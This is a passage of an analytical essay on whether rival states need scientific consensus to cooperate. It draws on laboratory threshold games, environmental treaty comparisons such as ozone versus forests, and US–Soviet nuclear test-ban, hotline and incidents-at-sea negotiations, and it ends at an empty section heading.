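The players in these games had little reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about the threshold, but governments have to decide whether to believe their scientists. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how 217 policymakers changed their minds when shown a forecast (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). More than half were negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations.

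The researchers asked each person how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C by 2100, by 2 to 3°C, by 3 to 4°C, or by more than 4°C. They then described one path for future emissions, showed 30 climate models' forecasts for it, and asked for the probabilities again, assuming that emissions followed that path.

About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, and 18 percent kept their original guesses. Most moved towards the forecast, but on average their new answers stayed closer to their original guesses than to the forecast. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers. Business students who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulation ended up closer to it than the real policymakers, although their initial guesses had been similar.

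Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations. Policymakers were more confident in their guesses than the students were, and negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. Some answers may also reflect doubt that emissions would follow the path respondents had been given. That would make the result much less damning, because those respondents were answering a different question rather than rejecting the science. The question was also hard. Only 18 percent of respondents gave four initial probabilities that added up to 100, and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

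Policymakers moved closer to the forecast when the chart showed each model's estimate as a separate dot instead of only the average and range, but the students responded about equally to every version.

This experiment measured beliefs, not cooperation, but it shows that a scientific consensus need not produce a shared assessment of the threat. Even before they saw the forecast, policymakers from emerging economies and from countries vulnerable to climate change thought extreme warming more likely than those from rich countries did. The conference still produced an agreement despite this difference.

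### From volunteers to rival states

None of the group games simulated disagreement among experts, which is the largest gap in this evidence on whether consensus is a precondition. Every player in a group received the same information, which in most versions included the range of possible thresholds and the odds of each. So the experiments can show that consensus is not enough, but they provide little evidence on whether rivals can cooperate without it. The games with unknown odds come closest to testing this, since players could form different guesses. A direct test would give two players conflicting estimates of the threshold and see whether they could still reach it together.

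The experiments confirm the models' prediction that a consensus can be useless when the range it covers is too wide. Players whose threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips all had the same correct facts, and their groups were almost certain to fail. Hurlstone and colleagues say climate science is in a similar position because researchers agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. Climate Central, a climate news and research organisation, reported Barrett's view that nobody will ever reduce this uncertainty to near zero.

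Agreement that a threshold exists may still help cooperation, even if its location is uncertain. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2013), players cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

Rival states also have less reason than the volunteers to trust the facts they are given. In the laboratory, a computer or a public draw sets the threshold, and nobody gains by lying about it. A government may suspect that its rival's scientists are skewing their estimates to get a better deal, and sometimes it will be right. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a modelling paper that counts climate change and the spread of AI among such dilemmas, points out that misinformation can create uncertainty about a threshold. A state that wanted to avoid restraint could therefore try to widen the range of thresholds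 that other states consider possible.

The experimenters also paid players for what they kept, not for finishing ahead of others. Suppose two rivals have €40 each, must contribute €40 between them, and lose 90 percent of what they have left if they fall short. If both pay €20, both keep €20. If only one pays €20, that player is left with €2 and the other with €4. A player who cares only about being ahead will refuse to pay, even though both know the exact threshold and refusing costs that player €16. Few governments care only about being ahead, but the more a government values its lead, the less a precise forecast will help cooperation.

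The longer games also made cheating easy to detect. After each round, the screen showed what every player had paid. The players were anonymous, but they had almost perfect verification at no cost, which armed rivals lack.

Most players also started with equal money, whereas states differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. The players who had kept their money still paid much less once they could choose for themselves. When players could announce how much they meant to pay in total, groups avoided disaster far more often, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that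 talking helped even groups whose members came from different cultures, but people from different cultures are not necessarily enemies.

Most of these differences make cooperation easier in a laboratory than between hostile governments, so the groups that succeeded are weak evidence that rival states would succeed. The groups that failed are somewhat better evidence that rival states would fail. They are not conclusive, because governments have tools that the students in Magdeburg lacked, such as offering a reluctant partner a trade deal or threatening to take one away.

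## Comparisons of environmental problems with and without treaties

In the laboratory games, every player in a group received the same facts, so the results cannot show whether states will cooperate while their experts disagree. Environmental treaties provide better evidence because governments have signed hundreds of them, scientists published what they knew at the time, and some problems that seem to need a treaty have never had one.

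### Why the missing treaties matter

Suppose a researcher studies twenty environmental treaties and finds that scientists agreed about the danger every time. This does not show that treaties require scientific agreement, because scientists may have agreed just as often about problems without treaties. If they did, their agreement does not explain why some problems got treaties and others did not. To find out whether agreement matters, the researcher has to study both kinds of problem.

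Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained in *International Nonregimes* that most comparative research in their field on how treaties arise covered only the successes, so it had no control group. For example, scholars had concluded that Haas's epistemic communities were critical to creating environmental treaties, but such communities have also been active on coral reefs, where governments had never opened formal negotiations.

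A single case of cooperation without scientific consensus would disprove the claim that consensus is required, but studying only successful cases cannot show that a condition they all share made cooperation possible.

It is hard to choose which missing treaties to study, because there are infinitely many and the absence of some, such as one on street litter, is unsurprising. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore count an issue as a "nonregime" only if at least three countries have a domestic policy on it and no international agreement exists. They consider a nonregime worth studying if all states could gain from an agreement and at least one other factor favours it, such as pressure from campaigners or the backing of the world's leading power, as is the case with deforestation. They count treaties even if they are ineffective, so their method can explain why states sign treaties but not whether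 signing changes anything.

### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so its thinning would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, even in countries that had never made products containing CFCs.

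Governments were discussing a treaty before anyone had observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer, and while the damage forecast by models was shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had and which left its factories room to expand. Each side proposed the measure that would cost it least. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed members to cooperate on research and share information but required no specific cuts. Dietz (2015), in *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment*, retraced the negotiations and found that some delegates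 understood the issue very poorly, even though the research was public.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected the solar cycle or a change in how air moved over the pole. Scientists had not settled the question by September 1987, when governments met in Montreal to agree on cuts to CFCs, and the negotiators largely left the Antarctic hole out of the case for a treaty.

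The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. They also had to freeze their consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and the Soviet Union obtained an allowance for factories it was already building.

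Firmer evidence arrived just after the Montreal meeting. Research aircraft had flown into the Antarctic ozone hole in August and September 1987 and found high concentrations of reactive chlorine where ozone had fallen sharply. Scientists released the first results about two weeks after the meeting. In March 1988 a large panel organised by the US space agency NASA concluded that man-made chlorine was probably the main cause of the hole, and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed in London to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

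Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the leading example of a treaty that followed scientific consensus, when that consensus was still partial. By 1987 most atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs would destroy some ozone, but they disagreed about how much and could not yet explain the Antarctic ozone hole, the one dramatic loss that anyone had measured. Governments promised that year to halve CFC consumption and promised to end it only after the evidence was stronger. This sequence is consistent with deeper cooperation needing firmer science, but manufacturers were also developing substitutes during those years, which would have made deeper cuts easier whatever the scientists found.

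### Ozone and forests compared

Radoslav Dimitrov, who led the work on nonregimes, had already compared ozone depletion with deforestation in a 2003 article. He asked what scientists knew about each problem's extent, causes and cross-border consequences, rather than whether they agreed. He judged this from the international scientific assessments that governments had at the time, which avoids the circular argument that governments must have known enough because they signed a treaty.

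Satellites and national inventories gave fairly good estimates of how much forest the world was losing, and the estimates improved over time. The main causes, such as farming and logging, were well known. Losing a forest can ruin the soil and water nearby, but it was much harder to determine how one country's clearing affected people in distant countries.

Governments have discussed a binding forest convention since 1990 without agreeing on one. Dimitrov concluded that ozone got a treaty and forests did not because of differences in knowledge about cross-border consequences. Without that knowledge, a government cannot tell whether it has any stake in what other countries do. The ozone negotiators did not know the full extent of the damage, but they knew that ultraviolet radiation was harmful and that the ozone layer protected everyone. The forest negotiators knew the extent of deforestation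 fairly well but knew little about its effects across borders.

If Dimitrov is right, rival states could cooperate without full scientific consensus. They could disagree about how large a danger is, provided they knew it would affect them both.

This kind of doubt persisted in later research on forests. Trees absorb carbon dioxide, so clearing them should warm the planet, but they also absorb more sunlight than open ground because they are darker, and they release water vapour. Dietz found that estimates of the forest area lost became highly accurate between 2001 and 2010, but these competing effects still made it difficult to say what a treaty would achieve for the climate. The more accurate estimates did not bring a treaty closer.

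Cost may instead explain why states agreed on a treaty for ozone but not for forests. Protecting a forest means giving up timber and farmland, whereas a company that stops making CFCs can sell another chemical. The cross-border consequences of deforestation were also doubtful, while those of ozone depletion were clear, so these two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered. Sovereignty was a further obstacle, since forests stand on national territory. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* treats national interests and sovereignty as no less important than knowledge in the ozone, climate and forest cases.

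*Science and International Policy* (Dimitrov 2006) extended the comparison to more successes and failures, including a treaty on air pollution and the lack of one on coral reefs. More cases help, but they can separate the effect of doubt about a problem's consequences from the effect of cost only if some combine clear consequences with high costs, or doubtful consequences with low costs.

### Experts or cheap substitutes?

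Haas studied the ozone negotiations and gave the experts much of the credit. In his account, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, with members in American agencies and the United Nations Environment Programme, identified the threat and took the evidence to governments and manufacturers. They helped persuade the United States to press for strict controls and influenced DuPont's decision to abandon CFCs. He thought the experts had influence partly because the science was not settled.

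Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed in 1994 that a government's position on a treaty depends on how badly the pollution hurts its country and how much stopping it would cost. A country that suffers badly and can stop cheaply pushes for a treaty, while one that suffers little and would pay a lot is reluctant. On this view, the United States pushed hard for a CFC treaty in 1987 because it had already given up most CFC spray cans and American producers wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions.

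The history of CFC substitutes partly supports both sides. Dietz reports that the CFC industry announced as early as 1980 that it could replace CFCs in uses other than spray cans, but that officials widely misunderstood the announcement. When industry representatives presented the same information in 1986, officials concluded that all CFCs could be replaced at a reasonable cost. Dietz could not establish whether the companies had presented the facts to serve their own interests or whether the officials of 1980 knew too little to understand them.

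Costs alone do not easily explain the outcome, since the same information about costs had so little effect in 1980. Somebody had to interpret that information, a role Haas attributed to experts. But in 1986 the manufacturers seem to have interpreted it, and they had a stake in the outcome. The threat of further American regulation had also given them more reason to talk about substitutes than in 1980.

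The positions governments took are harder to reconcile with Haas's reading. The Europeans and the Americans had access to the same papers, yet their 1985 proposals followed their existing policies and their producers' interests. But scientists clearly did discover the problem. CFCs are invisible and were once considered harmless, so nobody would have negotiated about them if chemists had not worked out that they damage the ozone layer. The ozone treaties did require science in that minimal sense. Weapons are different because governments can recognize the danger of a rival's missiles without scientific research.

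Others besides Downs and colleagues have doubted how much the protocol achieved. Young, in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, considers it a success but notes that some researchers see evidence that countries cut CFCs voluntarily. If they are right, the experts and the industry may have been arguing over a treaty that, at least at first, mostly recorded decisions governments would have made anyway.

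### Doubt about costs and doubt about benefits

Dietz tried to combine the two readings. Governments weigh costs against benefits, as the interest-based view holds, but they learn about both from science, which may be clear about one and vague about the other. Whether the uncertainty concerns the costs or the benefits therefore matters a great deal.

Suppose controlling a chemical will certainly cost a country 1, while the benefit could be anything from 0 to 20. The country could lose at most 1 and gain as much as 19, so signing a treaty is a reasonable bet. Now suppose the benefit is certainly 1, while the cost could be anything from 0 to 20. The country could gain at most 1 and lose as much as 19, so it has little reason to sign, even though the science is no more uncertain than in the first example. If costs and benefits are both uncertain, Dietz expected governments to do research together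 before committing to anything else.

Dietz tested this on two problems that got treaties and two that did not. Besides ozone and forests, he chose persistent organic pollutants and Arctic haze. The pollutants, which include the pesticide DDT and the industrial compounds known as PCBs, break down slowly and accumulate in animals. Arctic haze is a layer of pollution over the far north, mainly in winter and spring. For each problem, Dietz used citation analysis and searches of leading journals to find the most influential research. He then judged what that research implied about costs and benefits in each period and compared this with what governments did.

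| Problem and period | Costs of control | Benefits of control | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent pollutants, before 1960 | High | Low | No treaty | No treaty |
| Persistent pollutants, 1960–1985 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Joint research | Joint research |
| Persistent pollutants, 1986–1995 | Low | Uncertain | Treaty | No treaty |
| Persistent pollutants, 1996–2006 | Low | Uncertain | Treaty | Treaty |
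| Ozone, 1960–1973 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Joint research | Joint research |
| CFCs in spray cans, 1974–1985 | Low | Uncertain | Treaty | No binding cuts |
| Other CFCs, 1974–1985 | High | Uncertain | No treaty | No binding cuts |
| All CFCs, from 1986 | Low | High | Treaty | Treaty |
| Arctic haze, before 1975 | High | Low | No treaty | No treaty |
| Arctic haze, 1975–1990 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Joint research | None |
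| Arctic haze, 1991–2000 | High | Uncertain | No treaty | Joint research |
| Arctic haze, from 2001 | Uncertain | High | Unclear | No treaty |
| Forests, before 1990 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Joint research | No formal agreement |
| Forests, 1991–2010 | High | Uncertain | No treaty | No treaty |

Of the cases compared, persistent pollutants most clearly show states accepting scientific doubt about a treaty's benefits when the costs looked low. Researchers first thought of the pollutants as a local problem, but the issue moved onto the international agenda after the chemicals turned up far from any source. In 1998, countries in Europe and North America signed a protocol to restrict them, although considerable doubt remained about how much good it would do.

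New research had increased that doubt. The science of these chemicals seemed settled before 1960, but later findings called it into question. This case is hard to explain with a theory in which more knowledge steadily leads to more agreement and then to a treaty, because governments acted after the experts had become less sure.

By contrast, states did not make a treaty on Arctic haze. Pilots had noticed the haze by the 1950s, but researchers did not show until the 1970s that it was man-made and came from far away. Before 2006, researchers had two competing models of its effect on the climate. One implied that governments should reduce the haze to limit warming, and the other implied the opposite. In the earlier two-state example, this kind of doubt could block even a cheap pact.

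Eight of the fourteen rows clearly match the theory. Dietz attributes several of the failures to delay, since governments take time to react to new findings. This is plausible, but a prediction that can come true ten years late is difficult to refute. He found the case of spray cans more puzzling. Substitutes were cheap, and several countries had already banned CFCs in spray cans and lobbied for a treaty, yet the others refused. Dietz is inconsistent about haze after 2001. He expects no treaty in his summary of the case, but in his overall classification he puts it among the situations where one is likely.

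Cost alone predicts which rows have treaties about as well. Treaties appeared in two of the four rows where control looked cheap and in none of the other ten. No row shows states accepting large costs because scientists were certain, but none combines high costs with clearly high benefits, so the comparison could not have produced such a case.

The evidence that states cooperate despite uncertainty is also weaker than the number of cases, four, suggests. Dietz concedes that ozone after 1986 hardly counts, because he judges that most of the relevant uncertainty had been resolved. That judgment is generous given what was known about the Antarctic hole, but his scheme concerns whether action was worthwhile, not whether every question had been answered. This leaves the treaty on persistent pollutants as the only one that supports the claim. The four cases could not test the opposite claim, that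 states refuse to cooperate when benefits are low and costs uncertain, because none of them ever had that combination.

The low costs were partly a result of earlier domestic policy, not just a scientific finding. Many countries had restricted DDT and PCBs at home before they negotiated abroad, so a treaty required little more of them, and some of the pesticides had stopped working well anyway. Some countries had also restricted CFCs in spray cans before negotiating. Often, a few governments may act alone for domestic reasons, find that they can afford it, and then want everyone else to follow. Dietz also allows that governments can use scientific doubt as an excuse for refusing a treaty they dislike for other reasons, in which case the doubt would not have caused the failure.

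### What larger datasets add

Two research teams coded many treaties at once to try to avoid the limits of small comparisons. Miles (2002) and five co-authors compared fourteen international regimes, meaning sets of agreed rules on an issue and the bodies that run them. They split the regimes into components and periods to get 44 cases, 37 of which were usable. Team members wrote case studies and then turned their judgements into scores. For example, they rated each problem from 1 to 4 by how far the parties' interests conflicted.

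Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published a larger database in 2006, covering 23 regimes divided into 92 elements. Outside experts answered a questionnaire with more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded each of 80 elements, and a single expert coded each of the other 12. The resulting 172 sets of answers do not represent 172 different treaties.

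Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared the two datasets in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. In both, regimes tended to be less successful when the problem was poorly understood. In the smaller dataset, the average correlation between uncertainty and changed behaviour was −0.36, after controlling for other factors one at a time. In the larger one, the correlation between uncertainty and compliance was −0.30. Both correlations are moderate and leave much of the variation unexplained.

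Uncertainty did the most damage when interests also conflicted. Miles and his co-authors calculated that the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when capable institutions dealt with a well-understood problem on which interests did not seriously conflict. The odds were one to eight when institutions were weak, the problem was poorly understood and interests conflicted. Because the two situations differ in three ways, comparing them shows little about how much knowledge contributes by itself.

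Breitmeier and colleagues also used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that led to success. A solid base of knowledge was part of all but one of the successful combinations in the smaller dataset and all of the successful combinations in the larger one. They concluded that knowledge is an important part of most combinations that lead to success, but is not sufficient by itself.

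In the exceptional combination, the states pressing for action had more power than those resisting it, and the regime had strong institutions, such as majority voting and an active secretariat. Behaviour changed even without a solid base of knowledge. This is a possible counterexample to the strong claim, but it is only tentative evidence because a combination could qualify with just a few observations. Failure had many causes. Weak knowledge was part of six of the nine combinations that led to poor results in the smaller dataset, and in the larger one regimes often failed on problems that experts understood well.

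Some of the knowledge probably came from the treaties themselves. Regimes that did more to improve understanding of their problem also changed behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.59 in the smaller dataset and a weaker link to compliance in the larger one. Young considers producing shared knowledge an often overlooked function of such regimes. The Vienna Convention, for example, committed governments to joint research before they agreed on any cuts. Where this happens, consensus is partly a result of cooperation, and a researcher who finds experts in agreement under a mature treaty can easily assume, wrongly, that the agreement came first.

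Both datasets include only existing regimes, so their correlations describe which regimes worked but can't show what states need in order to sign a treaty. Dimitrov and his colleagues complained about this same gap.

### Judgement calls and missing rivals

The scores in these datasets are expert opinions, and experts did not always agree about the same regimes. States that wanted action had the advantage in power in 70 percent of cases in the larger dataset and 42 percent in the smaller one, partly because the datasets cover different regimes. But when coders disagreed about power in regimes that appear in both, those working on the larger dataset gave these states the stronger position about 70 percent of the time. In the first round of analysis, such an advantage appeared to help in one dataset and hurt in the other.

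Hindsight may also have biased judgements about knowledge, because most coders knew whether the treaties had worked. They may have remembered the science behind a successful treaty as clearer than it was, which would create a link between knowledge and success where none existed. Dietz reduced this risk by reconstructing what scientists had published in each period. He still had to decide when a body of research had moved from "uncertain" to "low cost", and because he compared only four problems, one or two different decisions could change the result.

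A further difficulty is that hardly any of these problems set rival states against each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the ozone treaties, but CFCs were not a source of their rivalry, and the main bargaining in 1985 and 1987 was between the United States and its European allies. The larger dataset includes the Barents Sea fisheries, which Norway, a NATO member, managed with the Soviet Union. It also includes the Antarctic regime, which, as Young points out, leading states launched at the height of the Cold War. But the 1959 Antarctic Treaty mainly dealt with territorial claims and kept military bases off the continent. Scientists were prominent in Antarctica, and their cooperation probably built some trust, but the treaty did not depend on their agreeing about the size of a danger.

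Dietz's case of Arctic haze may also show how rivalry affects research. Much of the pollution came from Eurasia, including the Soviet Union, and it affected countries on both sides of the Cold War. Under his theory, these countries should have started joint research in the late 1970s, when they knew the haze was man-made but not what effects it had. They agreed to do so only in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Dietz calls this a time lag, but the rivals may equally have been unwilling to study the problem together until they stopped being rivals. In that case, hostility delayed research that might have produced a consensus.

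Only one of the fourteen regimes in the smaller dataset concerns weapons, the one against the spread of nuclear arms. The others include tuna, whaling and oil spills. A single case cannot support a separate conclusion about military rivals. Dimitrov and colleagues list tactical nuclear weapons among the subjects on which governments have no treaty, but the detailed comparisons of what scientists knew and what governments then did have covered chemicals, haze and forests.

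## US–Soviet talks on nuclear tests, missile defence and crises, 1958–1972

Between 1958 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated repeatedly over their weapons, emergency communications and the behaviour of their navies. Because the same two governments negotiated each time, it is easier to see whether agreement among experts coincided with agreement between states.

### The scientists' agreement of 1958

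The campaign to ban nuclear tests began with concern about fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions in the air spread around the world. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man. Experts disagreed about how much harm fallout did to everyone else. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing continued. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more.

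The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. US President Dwight Eisenhower wanted an answer before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but he gave way. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was possible.

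The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that it was in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts quickly agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air and under water.

Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because a deep one releases no debris, only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted just one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Checking this requires clear signals at several stations, and the experts had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier.

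The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, and both sides agreed to recommend a network based on it. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* (1958) put the distance between posts at 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres. Penney expected the network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

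The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

This is one of the clearest cases of expert agreement between Cold War rivals, and it had some effect. The governments opened treaty talks on 31 October 1958, and from early November neither side tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. Both showed real restraint without a treaty or a monitoring network, although each had rushed through a large series of tests beforehand. An American panel later concluded that the Soviets had used the pause to prepare their next series.

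### New data and a big hole

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. The measurements suggested that the smallest explosion the network could reliably identify was about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, compared with the Geneva estimate of 20 to 100.

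A theory from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, made underground tests seem even harder to detect. Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would not crush the surrounding rock, and that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

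Some American experts thought the network of seismic posts could still work. The *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), by a group under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, proposed giving each post about 100 seismometers instead of ten and filling the gaps in earthquake regions with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart. The panel thought testing in an underground cavity would probably weaken the seismic signal only about tenfold.

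Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to show how far apart they now were:

| Question | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than such an explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |
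| Seismic magnitude of the 22-kiloton Blanca test | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Effect of a large cavity on the signal | Up to 300 times weaker | None, or possibly stronger |

The figures in the first two rows depend on each other, because if a one-kiloton explosion produces a weaker signal, many more earthquakes are strong enough to hide it.

Much of the gap came from the choice of readings. The structure of the Earth's upper mantle makes seismic waves weak at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres away. The Soviets left out readings from those stations, which raised the average magnitude, while the Americans included them. The American mathematician John Tukey said that other statisticians would find the Soviet approach very peculiar. The Soviets also complained that the American seismographs did not match the specifications agreed in 1958.

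Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but the records don't quite support the conclusion that the scientists were simply acting as diplomats. The Americans had no instructions to disagree with the Soviets, and nothing in the records shows that the Soviets didn't believe their own arguments. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, helped present the cavity theory even though it damaged the case for one. The science was uncertain enough that both sides could honestly argue for the answer that suited their governments.

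Later research showed that each side had been wrong about something. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that they could mistake about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China for a five-kiloton explosion, while Romney had predicted 100 to 500. The Soviets had therefore been closer to the truth about detection. But American experiments with chemical explosives supported the basic idea of the cavity theory, although the signal fell by less than a factor of 300. Such a cavity was hard to build, however. American engineers planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

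### Why no comprehensive ban followed

Doubts about detection clearly hurt the talks, and Richards and Zavales think they did much to prevent a comprehensive ban. But the governments were already arguing about other things. Before the new data arrived, Western delegates had rejected a Soviet draft partly because it had no sanctions for violators. The N.Z. Press Association reported in *Deadlock at Geneva* that in February 1959 the Soviets objected to international staff at the monitoring posts, even in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden.

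The governments also moved closer together just after their experts failed to agree. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Within weeks the Soviet Union accepted most of this, including joint research to lower the limit, but it also wanted a pause in smaller tests and did not accept a quota of inspections. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

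By 1962 research had removed some of the original difficulty. American scientists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and they expected to identify all but 10 to 15 of them. The United States reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from 20 a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. Seismologists could not determine the right number, because it depended on how much risk of cheating the Americans would accept and how much spying the Soviets feared. President John Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and many members of Congress opposed a comprehensive ban.

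By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. But governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

The experts' 1958 agreement is good evidence that expert agreement is not enough to produce a test ban. That agreement was based on one explosion and was arguably never very solid, but the later history is stronger evidence, because the science improved and the two governments still did not conclude the treaty. It is less clear whether a ban needed expert agreement. The talks failed while the experts were divided, but the experts had divided partly because their governments already were.

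### Leaving out the underground tests

Governments could avoid the seismic dispute by banning only the tests that everyone could detect. Eisenhower suggested a version of this in 1959, and the United States and Britain offered a fuller version in August 1962. The Soviet Union refused both times because underground testing would continue. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and both became more willing to compromise. In July 1963, Khrushchev dropped his demand for a pause in underground tests.

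The final negotiations in Moscow took ten days. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, who asked to meet Soviet colleagues but was told that they were all away or unavailable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, as well as any underground explosion that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders. It set up no inspections or monitoring network, leaving each side to monitor the other with its own instruments.

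Experts still disagreed about the danger of fallout when the Senate considered the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Some had warned in 1962 that radioactive iodine was reaching dangerous levels and might make milk unsafe, while Teller urged the Senate to reject the treaty, arguing that the country needed to test in the atmosphere. So the rivals did not need a scientific consensus on how large the danger was. They did have something close to a consensus that they could detect tests in the air and the sea, and the treaty mostly banned tests that could be detected. It also banned tests in space, although an American panel had found that these would be difficult to detect.

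This fits the earlier model, in which two rivals are tempted to cheat but a high enough chance of detection makes honesty worthwhile. For this treaty, agreeing about detection seems to have mattered more than agreeing about the danger.

More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The treaty then led the two superpowers to stop testing in the atmosphere. Some of this change might have happened anyway, because American testers had already begun to develop underground methods, partly to avoid waiting weeks for a safe wind. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and America's military chiefs had supported the treaty only on condition that an extensive underground programme continued.

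### Agreements after close calls

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban, their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This "hotline" was a teleprinter link that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a reserve. The agreement required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but not to send any messages, tell the truth in them or give up any weapons.

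The strategist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis, so experts deserve some credit for the idea. But both leaders learned during the crisis that slow messages were dangerous, and they didn't need a panel of scientists to establish it. Neither side had much reason to cheat, because a line that works for only one side is useless to both. This made the arrangement close to a pure coordination game. The governments first used the line in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

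American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft often followed and harassed each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the American aircraft carrier *Essex*. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required ships watching the other side to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Pilots could not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each country had to give at least three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

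The agreement required more of the parties than the hotline did, since captains and pilots had to give up tactics they had found useful. It seems to have worked. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the agreement did not end deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters.

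Both agreements rested on a shared assessment of the threat that owed almost nothing to scientific research. Anyone on the bridge of a destroyer can see that an approaching ship is a danger. The agreements are therefore counterexamples to the claim that rivals always need a scientific consensus to cooperate, but not to the narrower claim that they need one when only scientists can detect the danger. Both agreements also required little of either side, and neither reduced anyone's forces.

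### How an American theory may have reached Moscow

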